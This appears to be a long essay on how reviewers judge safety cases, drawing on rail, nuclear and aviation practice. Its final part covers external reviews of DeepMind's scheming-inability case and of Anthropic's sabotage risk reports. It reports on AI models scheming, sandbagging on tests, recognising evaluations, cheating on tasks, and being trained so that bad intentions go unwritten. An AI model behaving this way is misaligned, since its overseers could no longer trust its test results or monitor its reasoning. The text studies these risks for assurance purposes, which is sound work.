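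(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.76 / 0.84 ≈ 90%

The simulation helps, but it would help more if a bad sensor were less likely to pass. If the supplier let the reviewer choose the settings, and this cut the chance of a bad sensor passing from 40% to 5%, the same result would raise belief in the sensor to almost 99%.

A consultancy then sends a second report, which also finds that the sensor works. If the reviewer treats it as new evidence of the same strength, belief rises from 90% to about 96%. But if the consultancy only reran the supplier's simulation with the supplier's data, the second report would have come out much the same whether or not the sensor works, so belief should stay at about 90%. Counting the same evidence twice cuts the apparent doubt by more than half, from 10% to about 4%.

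This mistake is easy to make in a long safety case, because the same test can appear in a supplier's certificate, a consultant's summary and the hazard log. The reviewer can guard against it by tracing each item back to its source. In real cases, the evidence often overlaps only in part. If the consultancy had fixed a few of the supplier's errors, its report might deserve another point or two, but not six.

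The inputs to the calculation are personal judgements, so two honest reviewers could get quite different answers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, tried weighing evidence this way on an AI safety case and reported their results in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, instead of numbers. They found the exercise forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but its outputs were not directly useful. The method therefore seems useful mainly as a reason to ask, every time, whether the result would have looked the same if the claim were false, and there is usually little point in arguing over exact values.

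### Whether to write a case against safety

Some reviewers also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough or that nobody has shown it to be. Barrett and colleagues credit this idea to Bloomfield and two co-authors, who wrote Adelard's 2020 guide. A counter-case is partly a remedy for confirmation bias, which a reviewer can develop by following the safety case authors' reasoning in the order they present it. In their own review, Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was unsafe, an attitude they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

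A counter-case can also show how objections combine. Suppose the reviewer of the crossing raises two minor objections. Wet leaves can delay detection until the train is 900 metres away, and the barriers take 22 seconds to close in cold weather.

| Conditions | Time until a 100 mph train arrives | Time until the barriers are down |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 22.4 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Wet leaves | 20.1 seconds | 20 seconds |
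| Cold weather | 22.4 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Wet leaves and cold weather | 20.1 seconds | 22 seconds |

The company could answer each objection separately, because the barriers still close in time if only one of the problems occurs. On a cold, wet November morning both occur, and the train arrives about two seconds before the barriers are down. A reviewer working through a list of separate comments might well mark both as resolved, but one who has to argue that "a train could reach the crossing while the barriers are open" has a reason to consider them together.

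Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more sceptical. They criticise Clymer and colleagues for briefly suggesting, in an influential paper on AI safety cases, that reviewers consider "risk cases" alongside safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They add that risk cases were originally designed to replace safety cases, not accompany them.

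The Ministry's own procedure still uses the name "Safety Case". An organisation could reject Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename the whole document because the change would mean rewriting its rules and contracts for little benefit, and still welcome a reviewer who argues the other side. The rejection that Feakins and colleagues report is therefore a reason not to claim that industry has tried and approved risk cases, but it isn't much evidence against counter-cases.

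One better objection is that a good safety case should already contain the evidence against itself, and a separate document might encourage the safety case's authors to leave that evidence to someone else. The UK Ministry of Defence's procedure even has a heading for what to do if the safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough. Supporters can reply that authors ought to be this candid but often aren't, as with the Nimrod safety case, and that a reviewer can't wait for them to improve.

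A counter-case could also shift the burden of proof. If the reviewer argues that the crossing is dangerous and the company refutes the argument, managers may conclude that the crossing is safe, when they have learned only that one argument against it failed. The reviewer can reduce this risk by arguing only that the company hasn't shown the crossing to be safe, which is enough to justify a rejection.

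Reviewers can exaggerate as well. Someone whose job is to make the case against a system will tend to find one, and may become as attached to it as the company is to its own. A counter-case should therefore meet the same standards of evidence, and the company should be able to challenge it. In the crossing example, the company might produce weather records to show how often wet leaves and severe cold occur together.

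In most cases, cost should probably decide whether a reviewer lists defeaters or writes a counter-case. For a replacement valve or a tenth identical radio, a list of defeaters is enough. A counter-case makes more sense when a wrong approval could kill many people, when the system is so new that there is no trusted list of its hazards, or when the reviewer has several objections that the applicant keeps answering one at a time.

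## Whether guided review catches the pitfalls

Organisations pay for expert reviewers and for the engineers who answer their questions, so they should want to know whether the work makes anything safer. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) called the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases "weak". All three authors work at the University of York, where Tim Kelly developed much of the method, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. Buhl and colleagues also found little evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

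There is even less evidence on review guidance, because the main studies are about whether safety cases are useful at all. Their results wouldn't show whether a guide helps the reviewer. Engineers might learn a lot from writing a safety case that nobody reviews properly, and a good reviewer might do just as well without a guide.

### What the studies measured

In *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* (2012), the Health Foundation, a British charity, examined practice in six industries to see what hospitals could learn. It credited safety cases with making people think about risk in a structured way, bringing evidence together and making unspoken assumptions explicit. It also warned that they can become a paper exercise, stop reflecting everyday work, or be written by the wrong people. The report surveyed how industries use safety cases but didn't compare accident rates with and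 without them, so it supports little more than the claim that the benefits are plausible and the pitfalls familiar.

NASA sponsored a more direct attempt, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), which used a literature review and expert interviews to examine seven claims about assurance cases. "Assurance case" is a broader term than "safety case" and covers security and other properties as well as safety. The table paraphrases the study's verdicts as summarised in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025). The last column suggests what a stronger test would measure.

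| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded, from history and expert consensus | A definition of "suitable" that researchers fix before they know the outcome |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easily substantiated | The hazards each method finds in the same system |
| They allocate responsibility better | Appears well backed | Whether staff can name the owner of each hazard |
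| They organise information better | True, but the rigour can make them hard to read | How long operators take to find a safety limit |
| They cope with modern certification problems | Largely well supported, especially for complex or new technology | Serious faults that come to light after approval |
| They are an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience | Cost and time on similar projects |
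| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded | How courts and inquiries treat them after accidents |

These verdicts are less encouraging than they sound. The first claim is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can explain a failure by saying the method wasn't suitable there. The second would be true of almost anything an engineer added to the conventional methods. Establishing due diligence protects the organisation in court but doesn't necessarily protect passengers.

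The interviews may also overstate the value of safety cases, because people who have spent years on them are likely to think the time was well spent, and they seldom see how the same project would have gone without a safety case. They can still provide useful details. For example, an engineer may remember that writing the argument exposed a missing alarm, which is especially useful if the design records confirm it.

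*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners. Interviews with so few people can reveal problems nobody had thought of, but they provide little evidence of how common those problems are. Even if the nine were a random sample of the profession and all agreed on something, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 72% of practitioners agree.

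None of this shows that the alternatives are better. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, point out that software in aviation and similar industries has a good safety record, but little is known about whether its standards work. A regulator that abandoned safety cases for lack of evidence would probably have to replace them with something that also lacks evidence.

### Why researchers can't just count accidents

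Neither the Health Foundation nor the NASA-sponsored team had a control group, and a controlled trial with accidents as the outcome would take too long to be practical. Suppose 400 offshore platforms each have a one in 1,000 chance of a major accident per year, and guided review would halve that risk. Researchers pick 200 platforms at random and give their reviewers a guide. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, the trial would have to run until there had been about 47 accidents in the unguided group and 24 in the guided group, which would take roughly 235 years.

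Besides the wait, a fair comparison is hard to arrange. Habli and colleagues note that doing the safety work twice on one system, by two methods, would be so expensive that senior managers are unlikely to approve it. If researchers compare different systems instead, differences between the systems could explain the results. Regulators also review the most dangerous sites most thoroughly, so those sites could have the most accidents even if every review helped.

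Historical comparisons have a similar problem. Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations after Piper Alpha, and the offshore industry changed much besides its safety cases, so nobody could credit any later fall in accidents to one reform. A short run without accidents is even weaker evidence. The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) warns that an organisation that looks only at outcomes can't tell whether it has been safe by design or by luck.

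Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how a safety case is supposed to change what people do. They think it pointless to test whether safety cases have any effect, since paying for them takes money from other safety work, which is already an effect. They want researchers to compare rival explanations of what safety cases do, including unflattering ones, such as that they only make engineers feel safer.

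In an example from Habli and colleagues, one team writes a structured safety argument for aircraft software, another keeps a detailed hazard log, and a third produces the documents that the industry's software standard requires. Researchers would first use interviews and observation to see which team best understands how the software could contribute to an accident, then count safety events over five years of service. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might make little difference to a conventional wheel-braking system but prevent some events on an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself, which would fit the common view that safety cases are most useful for new technology. They admit that such a study would be expensive and might not attract funding.

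A study of review guidance could be much cheaper, because it could count faults found instead of accidents. Researchers would plant ten known faults in a realistic safety case and ask some reviewers to use a guide and others to work without one. Nine reviewers per group would give each group 90 chances to find a fault, which would usually be enough to detect an improvement if the guide raised the share of faults found from 30% to 50%. In practice, the study would need somewhat more reviewers, because some are better than others. The researchers who classified fallacies in safety arguments planned similar trials.

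Researchers who know the guide may plant the faults it describes, so someone else should choose the faults for the trial, preferably from real safety cases that failed. The trial should also count false alarms, because a guide that makes reviewers object to everything would score well on faults found. The hardest Nimrod faults to find weren't visible in the document, so a desk experiment wouldn't show whether a guide gets reviewers to go and look at the aircraft.

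### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks safety cases can do harm even if they cost nothing. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. An engineer given that task looks for successful tests and for reasons to discount failures. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

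The objection also applies to reviewers. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised her point this way: a safety case leads the regulator into the same mindset as the people presenting it. This seems plausible, since a reviewer who spends three weeks checking an author's chapters may never think of a hazard the author left out.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, replied by asking why confirmation bias doesn't badly affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the US regulator. Many of them work for the manufacturer, and airliners are very safe. But these engineers mostly check designs against detailed published requirements. Their record supports prescriptive rules at least as much as it supports the idea that confirmation bias is harmless, so Ladkin's reply offers little support for safety cases.

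A later post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), disputes the use of the term "confirmation bias" here. According to the post, Leveson had noticed that people working under a safety case regime are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe than people who apply specific precautions and tick them off. The post accepts that this may be so but wants to keep "confirmation bias" for its original meaning. The distinction matters because an adversarial reviewer should help if the problem is bias, but regulators may need more fixed requirements, such as UL 4600's mandatory prompts, if a free choice of argument is letting weak arguments through.

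Habli and colleagues accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk, but they reject the objections that rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development. They are right about the method, since military aviation now requires a safety case from the concept phase, but they are less convincing about practice, because late cases are common enough that Kelly gave them a name.

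Critics also cite the loss of the Nimrod aircraft. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* lists safety cases as a major contributor to that loss, and describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave condemned the Nimrod safety case but wanted to keep the method. His evidence shows that a bad safety case can reassure people who ought to be worried, but not whether the same people would have done better with a checklist.

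An experiment could test the bias directly. One group of reviewers would receive a complete safety case, and another would receive the same drawings, test results and incident reports without the argument. Both would list the ways the system could kill someone. If the second group found more hazards, reviewers should do as ONR tells its inspectors and work out what they expect before they read the case. If the first group found more, the argument would be helping them understand the system, as its advocates claim.

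In the meantime, Leveson's advice that reviewers should try to show that a system is unsafe is easy to follow. A reviewer who tries this and fails has learned more than one who set out to confirm that the system is safe. The main drawbacks are that it takes time and strains relations, and guidance can ease the strain by making it clear that the reviewer is supposed to be difficult.

### What auditors did on the railways

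On 5 October 1999, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. British train operators already needed accepted safety cases. The danger was known, since drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years.

At the inquiry, which Lord Cullen chaired, Major Holden gave the evidence about auditors and paper trails that Haddon-Cave later quoted. An auditor who checks only compliance with the accepted safety case could confirm that a company recorded every time a train passed a red signal and discussed it at the required meeting, without ever asking why trains kept passing the same signal.

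This is one experienced man's testimony, and we can't tell from it what share of audits were like that. It is useful because his two explanations need different remedies. A good guide, with training, could help the auditors who lacked skill, but it would do less for those who thought that judging the safety case wasn't their job. If the contract is for a compliance check, an auditor who has read every list of pitfalls may still do only that, because the client pays for nothing else and may not welcome a finding that the document it spent two years getting approved is inadequate.

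The UK military provides a rough before-and-after comparison. Haddon-Cave's and Kelly's lists of faults in safety cases were both public by 2009, yet the same faults were still common enough for the Military Aviation Authority to rewrite its rules in 2019. Nobody knows how bad the cases would have been without the lists, but publishing them evidently wasn't enough. The 2019 changes were mostly about who owns a case, when it starts and who must endorse it.

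### The complaint that review breeds paper

The nuclear industry has the opposite complaint. In 2025 the Prime Minister appointed a taskforce under the economist John Fingleton to find out why Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) made 47 recommendations and blamed regulators, government and industry.

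The Taskforce describes a self-reinforcing process. Nuclear operators fear the delay and embarrassment of an adverse finding, so they rarely challenge regulators and tend to overcomplicate their solutions. They want each case to succeed "right first time" and add safety measures that cost far more than the law requires. The cases become longer and more technical, and neither the operator nor the regulator has enough staff to handle them, so both hire consultants, who have little reason to simplify anything. People end up "unable to see the wood for the trees", the phrase Haddon-Cave used for the same fault 16 years earlier.

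One example in the review shows how this happens without anyone demanding it. An operator told the Taskforce that it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like it. The regulator said that nobody had asked. A clearer guide might have helped, but so would asking the regulator. The operator had little to gain from asking, because much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has weak financial reasons to cut costs.

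At Winfrith, a former reactor site in Dorset, contractors had been removing asbestos for four years when their approved plan was withdrawn because of a change of regulators. The site operator had to get an asbestos licence, although its contractor already had one. This took 12 months and cost about £8.5 million, and the work didn't change. It is a good example of a pointless approval, but weak evidence about whether reviewing a safety case is worthwhile, because it concerned an asbestos licence.

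The Taskforce's evidence has limits similar to those of the evidence on the other side. Fingleton didn't cite the consultation responses in the main text, partly so that people could speak openly, which makes the general claims hard for outsiders to check. The Taskforce's job was to find faster and cheaper ways to build without compromising safety, and it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. A coalition of 25 civil society groups said the proposals in the Taskforce's interim report lacked "credibility and rigour", according to e-mc2.gr's *UK ‘most expensive place’ to build nuclear power, review finds*. Interviews and case studies can establish that some review is wasteful, but not how much review an operator could drop before missing something that matters.

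### How the government and the regulator responded

The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) called safety cases "excessively detailed" and said they should become concise statements that operators own and understand, instead of documents that consultancies write as a formality. The government promised to agree a strategic direction by the end of that summer and to have new methods fully in use by summer 2027. At a meeting with the regulator, also in March 2026, senior executives from nuclear sites committed to simpler structures, according to ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026).

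The shorter inspectors' guide of June 2026 is a direct result of the review, as ONR has said. But the guide changes what inspectors read, while the Taskforce's diagnosis was mainly about operators' fears and consultants' earnings. ONR's chief executive, Mike Finnerty, seems to agree, since S&P Global quotes him as saying that recommendations such as the safety case reset call for a change of mindset in the industry.

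It is too early to see results. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that the Centre for British Progress had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. ONR could learn fairly soon whether the reset is working by tracking the length of new cases, the number of questions inspectors have to ask and the time operators take to find a safety limit. Length alone would be a poor measure, because an author can shorten a case by deleting the uncertainties. Lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers also point out that a case must still contain enough technical detail to satisfy ONR.

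In the defence nuclear programme, the Taskforce found that two further layers of internal reviewers were re-examining technical details that Rolls-Royce, the technical authority, had already checked. It recommends that the first layer do most of the technical review. The second would check that people follow the process and examine selected high-risk areas, and the independent third layer would check that management arrangements work. This could revive an old pitfall, because the later layers would examine less of the technical detail.

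This would save effort, but it would also move the most independent people furthest from the engineering and towards the kind of audit that Holden criticised. Two readers in the fallacy study found mostly different faults in the same arguments, which suggests that a second technical review by a fresh reader is often worthwhile, though having a third team rerun the same calculation with the same data probably isn't. The targeted checks in the second layer could preserve most of the benefit if reviewers choose their own targets and have the time and skill to investigate them fully.

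### Ignorance and incentives

Guidance is most likely to help reviewers catch faults that they could see but don't know to look for. These include a failure rate without a unit, an early assumption that later chapters treat as fact, and test results from conditions unlike those in service. Pointing them out takes little courage, and authors can often correct them with modest work. In the fallacy study, many such faults were obvious once someone had marked them, so a list should help. This is still an inference, and the planted-fault experiment would be a good way to check it.

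A guide can also help somewhat with missing hazards by having the reviewer examine how the authors searched for hazards and write down what they expect to find before reading. It can't supply knowledge that nobody has, so it is most limited for new kinds of system.

Excess length persists for a different reason. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance the regulator will reject its case, and that a rejection would cost £10 million in delays. Its consultants offer to add 300 pages for £100,000, which they think will cut the chance to 15%. The extra pages would save an average of £500,000 in delays, so the operator buys them, even if it knows nobody on the site will read them. The regulator's advice to be concise doesn't change this calculation, but sending back bloated cases would, because extra pages would then make rejection more likely.

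Outsourcing and late safety work persist for similar reasons. A project manager who hires consultants gets a finished document without taking engineers off other work, and one who delays the analysis until the design is settled avoids learning anything that would upset the schedule. Both managers may know the pitfalls well. The operators who inherit the aircraft or plant bear the consequences, so the military rule that they must endorse the early reports seems more promising than another warning.

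Reviewers have incentives too. An assessor who depends on the company for the next contract has a reason to keep criticism mild, which leads to shallow review. A regulator's inspector may be blamed for an accident but seldom for asking one question too many, which leads to the caution Fingleton complained of. One industry can easily have both problems. Telling every reviewer to be tougher would make the inspectors more cautious, and telling them all to be proportionate would give the assessors an excuse for mild criticism.

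Some regulators already have rules that discourage companies from submitting a poor case and relying on the regulator to fix it. ONR doesn't raise the rating of a submission that its own inspectors had to bring up to standard, and Australia's offshore regulator normally allows only two requests for more information before it rejects a new case. Such rules will probably do more to reduce faults of this kind than a longer list of pitfalls.

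## What the first external reviews of frontier AI safety cases found

The first external reviewers of frontier AI safety cases saw only what the companies had published or agreed to share. They also couldn't reject a safety case, whereas Australia's offshore regulator can reject one that still falls short after two rounds of questions.

In April 2026 Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and their colleagues reviewed an argument that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, working almost entirely from public documents. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed a series of risk reports by another developer, Anthropic, and has usually seen confidential material. These reports aren't called safety cases, but they use claims and evidence to argue that the risk from Anthropic's models is low, so much the same questions apply.

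### What Google DeepMind claimed

DeepMind's safety case, from May 2025, is about "scheming", in which an AI model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. DeepMind didn't try to prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro had good aims, which would be much harder. It argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming even if its aims were bad:

- To cause severe harm, a model would need to be as stealthy as the most capable humans. It would also need basic "situational awareness", meaning that it knows enough about itself and its surroundings to make use of the knowledge.
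- The model's results on five tests of stealth and 11 tests of situational awareness show that it lacks these abilities.
- Lacking either one would be enough to prevent severe harm.

### How the reviewers worked

The team had six members, who each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety assurance, AI governance, machine learning and the testing of AI models, though some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the work went roughly in this order:

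1. The team studied safety cases and the Assurance 2.0 method.
2. Each member read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts.
3. They examined its purpose, scope and logic. Two members took separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work.
4. They drew up their own description of the system that DeepMind was calling safe.
5. They worked out for themselves how such a system could cause severe harm.
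6. Some members weighed the test results, while others looked for evidence against DeepMind's premises.
7. They wrote three counter-cases.

### Purpose, scope and setting

The reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to make a decision. DeepMind cites the case in its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests it mattered for the release. But a later version of DeepMind's safety framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory, so the case may have been research. Barrett and colleagues judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was only research, DeepMind had no obligation to supply much of what they found missing.

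DeepMind also didn't define "severe harm". In another paper it left the threshold for society to decide. That is a respectable view, but nobody can check a claim that a model won't cause severe harm without knowing what counts as severe. The reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures thousands.

The claim was also broader than the argument. In the diagram of the case, DeepMind says that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the supporting text covers only harm through scheming. A misaligned model could also do damage openly or by mistake.

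The next problem was that DeepMind mostly tested the language model alone, although people use such a model with software that gives it instructions, memory, tools and access to files. Other software monitors it, and somebody approves its work. The reviewers described a system with 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered one of them. That isn't enough to support a claim about the whole system, because the other components can supply abilities that the model lacks by itself. For example, a model that can't work out where it is running may find this in its instructions.

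The deployment setting was just as vague. DeepMind wrote about "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people rely on. The same model could do far more damage if it were deployed across Google.

DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months, but didn't say what result or change would invalidate it sooner. Situational awareness and planning make a model more useful, so DeepMind was presumably trying to improve the abilities that the safety argument relied on the model lacking. Nuclear operators seldom have this problem, because they aren't trying to make their fuel more hazardous.

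### The unsupported premise

DeepMind requires so much stealth because, it argues, people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. An AI model under similar oversight would therefore have to be exceptionally good at hiding its actions to cause such harm. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for this. The reviewers found only a short paragraph, in which DeepMind says that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company.

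They then looked for counterexamples, in which companies did serious damage without anyone needing to be stealthy. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

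The Knight Capital example is the weaker of the two, because the loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about a model that causes harm on purpose. But if ordinary checks can miss an honest mistake that costs billions, DeepMind needs to explain why those checks would reliably stop deliberate damage. It also needs to show that companies will supervise AI as closely as they supervise people, even though AI works faster and produces more output than anyone can read.

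### What the tests supported

The reviewers graded how strongly the test results supported each step of the argument:

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model did poorly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

In nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted the 11 as about three distinct tests.

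This greatly affects what we can conclude when a model fails all the tests. If the tests were 11 independent samples of what situational awareness makes possible, we could say with 95% confidence that the model would pass no more than 24% of similar tests. With three samples, the limit rises to 63%.

The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's safety case and two were weak evidence against it. DeepMind acknowledged that a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging", but gave no reason to rule this out. The results are therefore better evidence that the model has an ability than that it lacks one.

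More tests of the same kind wouldn't fix everything. According to one of the counter-cases, testing a product is never enough by itself in a safety-critical industry. DeepMind didn't say who could stop a deployment, how it would retest the model after an update, or whether the people running the tests were competent. The Nimrod safety case similarly didn't cover the organisation behind it.

### What DeepMind got right

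Barrett and colleagues praise the case's clear structure and thoughtful tests, which DeepMind released for others to use. They consider the case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, and regard its gaps as typical of the field.

DeepMind was also fairly open about the weaknesses, and had already named ten of the 20 defeaters the reviewers list. It had written that AI might get weaker oversight than people do, that its tests might be too specific, and that it had very few human results to compare with. But it didn't explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. ONR would probably call this case more balanced than many it receives, but still incomplete.

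The review was possible because the company had published its argument. Outsiders have much less to criticise when a company publishes only a confident summary, so harsh reviews could lead companies to publish less. The reviewers recognised this risk and tried to be constructive.

### Which steps were worth the effort

The first reading probably yielded the most for the effort it took. The six members' combined initial notes already contained many of the later findings and clearly showed that the case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI, testing and safety assurance noticed more.

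At the end, the team reread these first notes and found a few good points that the structured work had missed. For example, DeepMind had asked whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to, and had treated the ability to scheme as something a model either has or lacks, with no degrees in between. Any review team could keep its first notes and check them at the end, which takes very little effort.

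Rebuilding what DeepMind hadn't supplied took much more work, because the team had to write its own system description, analysis of how harm could occur, and estimate of how rigorous the case needed to be. The team says that with closer contact with DeepMind, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. ONR tells its inspectors to do the same with a submission that isn't ready.

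The reviewers still think that external reviewers should do some of this analysis themselves before seeing the developer's version. Doing so gave them a deeper understanding of the system and kept them from simply adopting DeepMind's view of the dangers. Formally weighing the evidence was the least productive step, and they recommend it only if there is time. They didn't assess overall confidence in the claim because too many problems in the argument were unresolved.

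The team published no breakdown of hours by step, so this ranking is based on its members' impressions. They also had a strong reason to find value in their own review. Having a second team review the same case separately would be a better test, especially since two readers agreed so little in the earlier study of fallacies.

### What METR learned by asking

Anthropic wrote its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety policy. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

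According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review, and sample data from tests of the models' behaviour. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training hadn't penalised the model for writing down bad intentions while it reasoned. Developers can monitor a model by reading its reasoning, but this becomes harder if such a penalty teaches the model to leave its intentions out.

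Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. An outsider could hardly have discovered this from the published text, and Anthropic itself apparently hadn't known. METR's most useful step here was to ask a specific question and then press for details, which is very close to what ONR advises about verbal assurances.

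METR was less able to check the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the completed checklist, but had interviewed only one by the time it finished. That person's account broadly matched the company's. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computation behind its models had grown.

METR asked more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic privately answered one of them by saying that an experiment on the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and had probably overstated that ability. The answer made METR slightly less worried about the model, but METR also thought it more likely that other experiments in the report had faults nobody had caught.

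Reviewers could find some problems without special access. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR compared this with another document Anthropic had published, which showed that three of the 16 had originally said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them.

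These respondents may have misunderstood the question the first time. But METR was concerned that the follow-up had pressured them, and the report didn't describe how the company conducted it. If the company asked only people with unwelcome answers to reconsider, the follow-up could only shift the results in the company's favor.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed with the main conclusion of both reports, but in March 2026 it had two major objections to the reasoning. It objected that Opus 4.6 might recognise when Anthropic was testing it, which would make good behaviour in the tests less reassuring, and that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of the limits of what the model could do by itself. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests.

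METR had some evidence of its own that the tests had missed things. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, although it hadn't checked both models the same way.

It still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because people had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That was reasonable evidence, but it was not part of Anthropic's argument.

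METR's rating scale makes this combination easy to overlook. An issue counts as "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the report's conclusion, so a poorly argued report can have no critical issues if METR believes the conclusion for other reasons. A nuclear inspector instead asks whether the dutyholder has shown that the plant is safe. If it hasn't, the case fails even if the inspector believes the plant is probably safe.

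METR came closer to the nuclear approach in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about AI automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says the report doesn't adequately support this conclusion. METR had reached the same verdict in its original review and kept it after considering the changes Anthropic planned to make.

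### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic revised its reports. During the first review, significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, although some of the final issues were new. After the March 2026 review, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic hadn't said clearly enough which abilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

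Most of these changes improved the report without necessarily making the models safer. METR also recommended practical improvements. Anthropic was automatically monitoring only 10% of employees' work with its coding tool, and METR wanted this closer to 100%. If the monitoring covered a random tenth of sessions and caught every problem in them, a problem would have to occur in 29 sessions to have a 95% chance of being caught at least once. Expanding the monitoring would therefore be much more valuable than rewording the section about it.

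METR published reviews of both the original and the revised report, and METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original. That review lets outsiders see what the company first thought was good enough. ONR's refusal to raise a rating after its inspectors have helped to fix a case has the same advantage.

### A dispute about a factor of two

Anthropic published a much longer report in August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day, the report is 186 pages long and Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In March, METR had questioned the evidence for the "very low" rating, but it isn't clear whether this influenced the change.

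METR first reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a fairly light review that relied only on the internal version of the report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

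The review of the section on automated research was much more thorough. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

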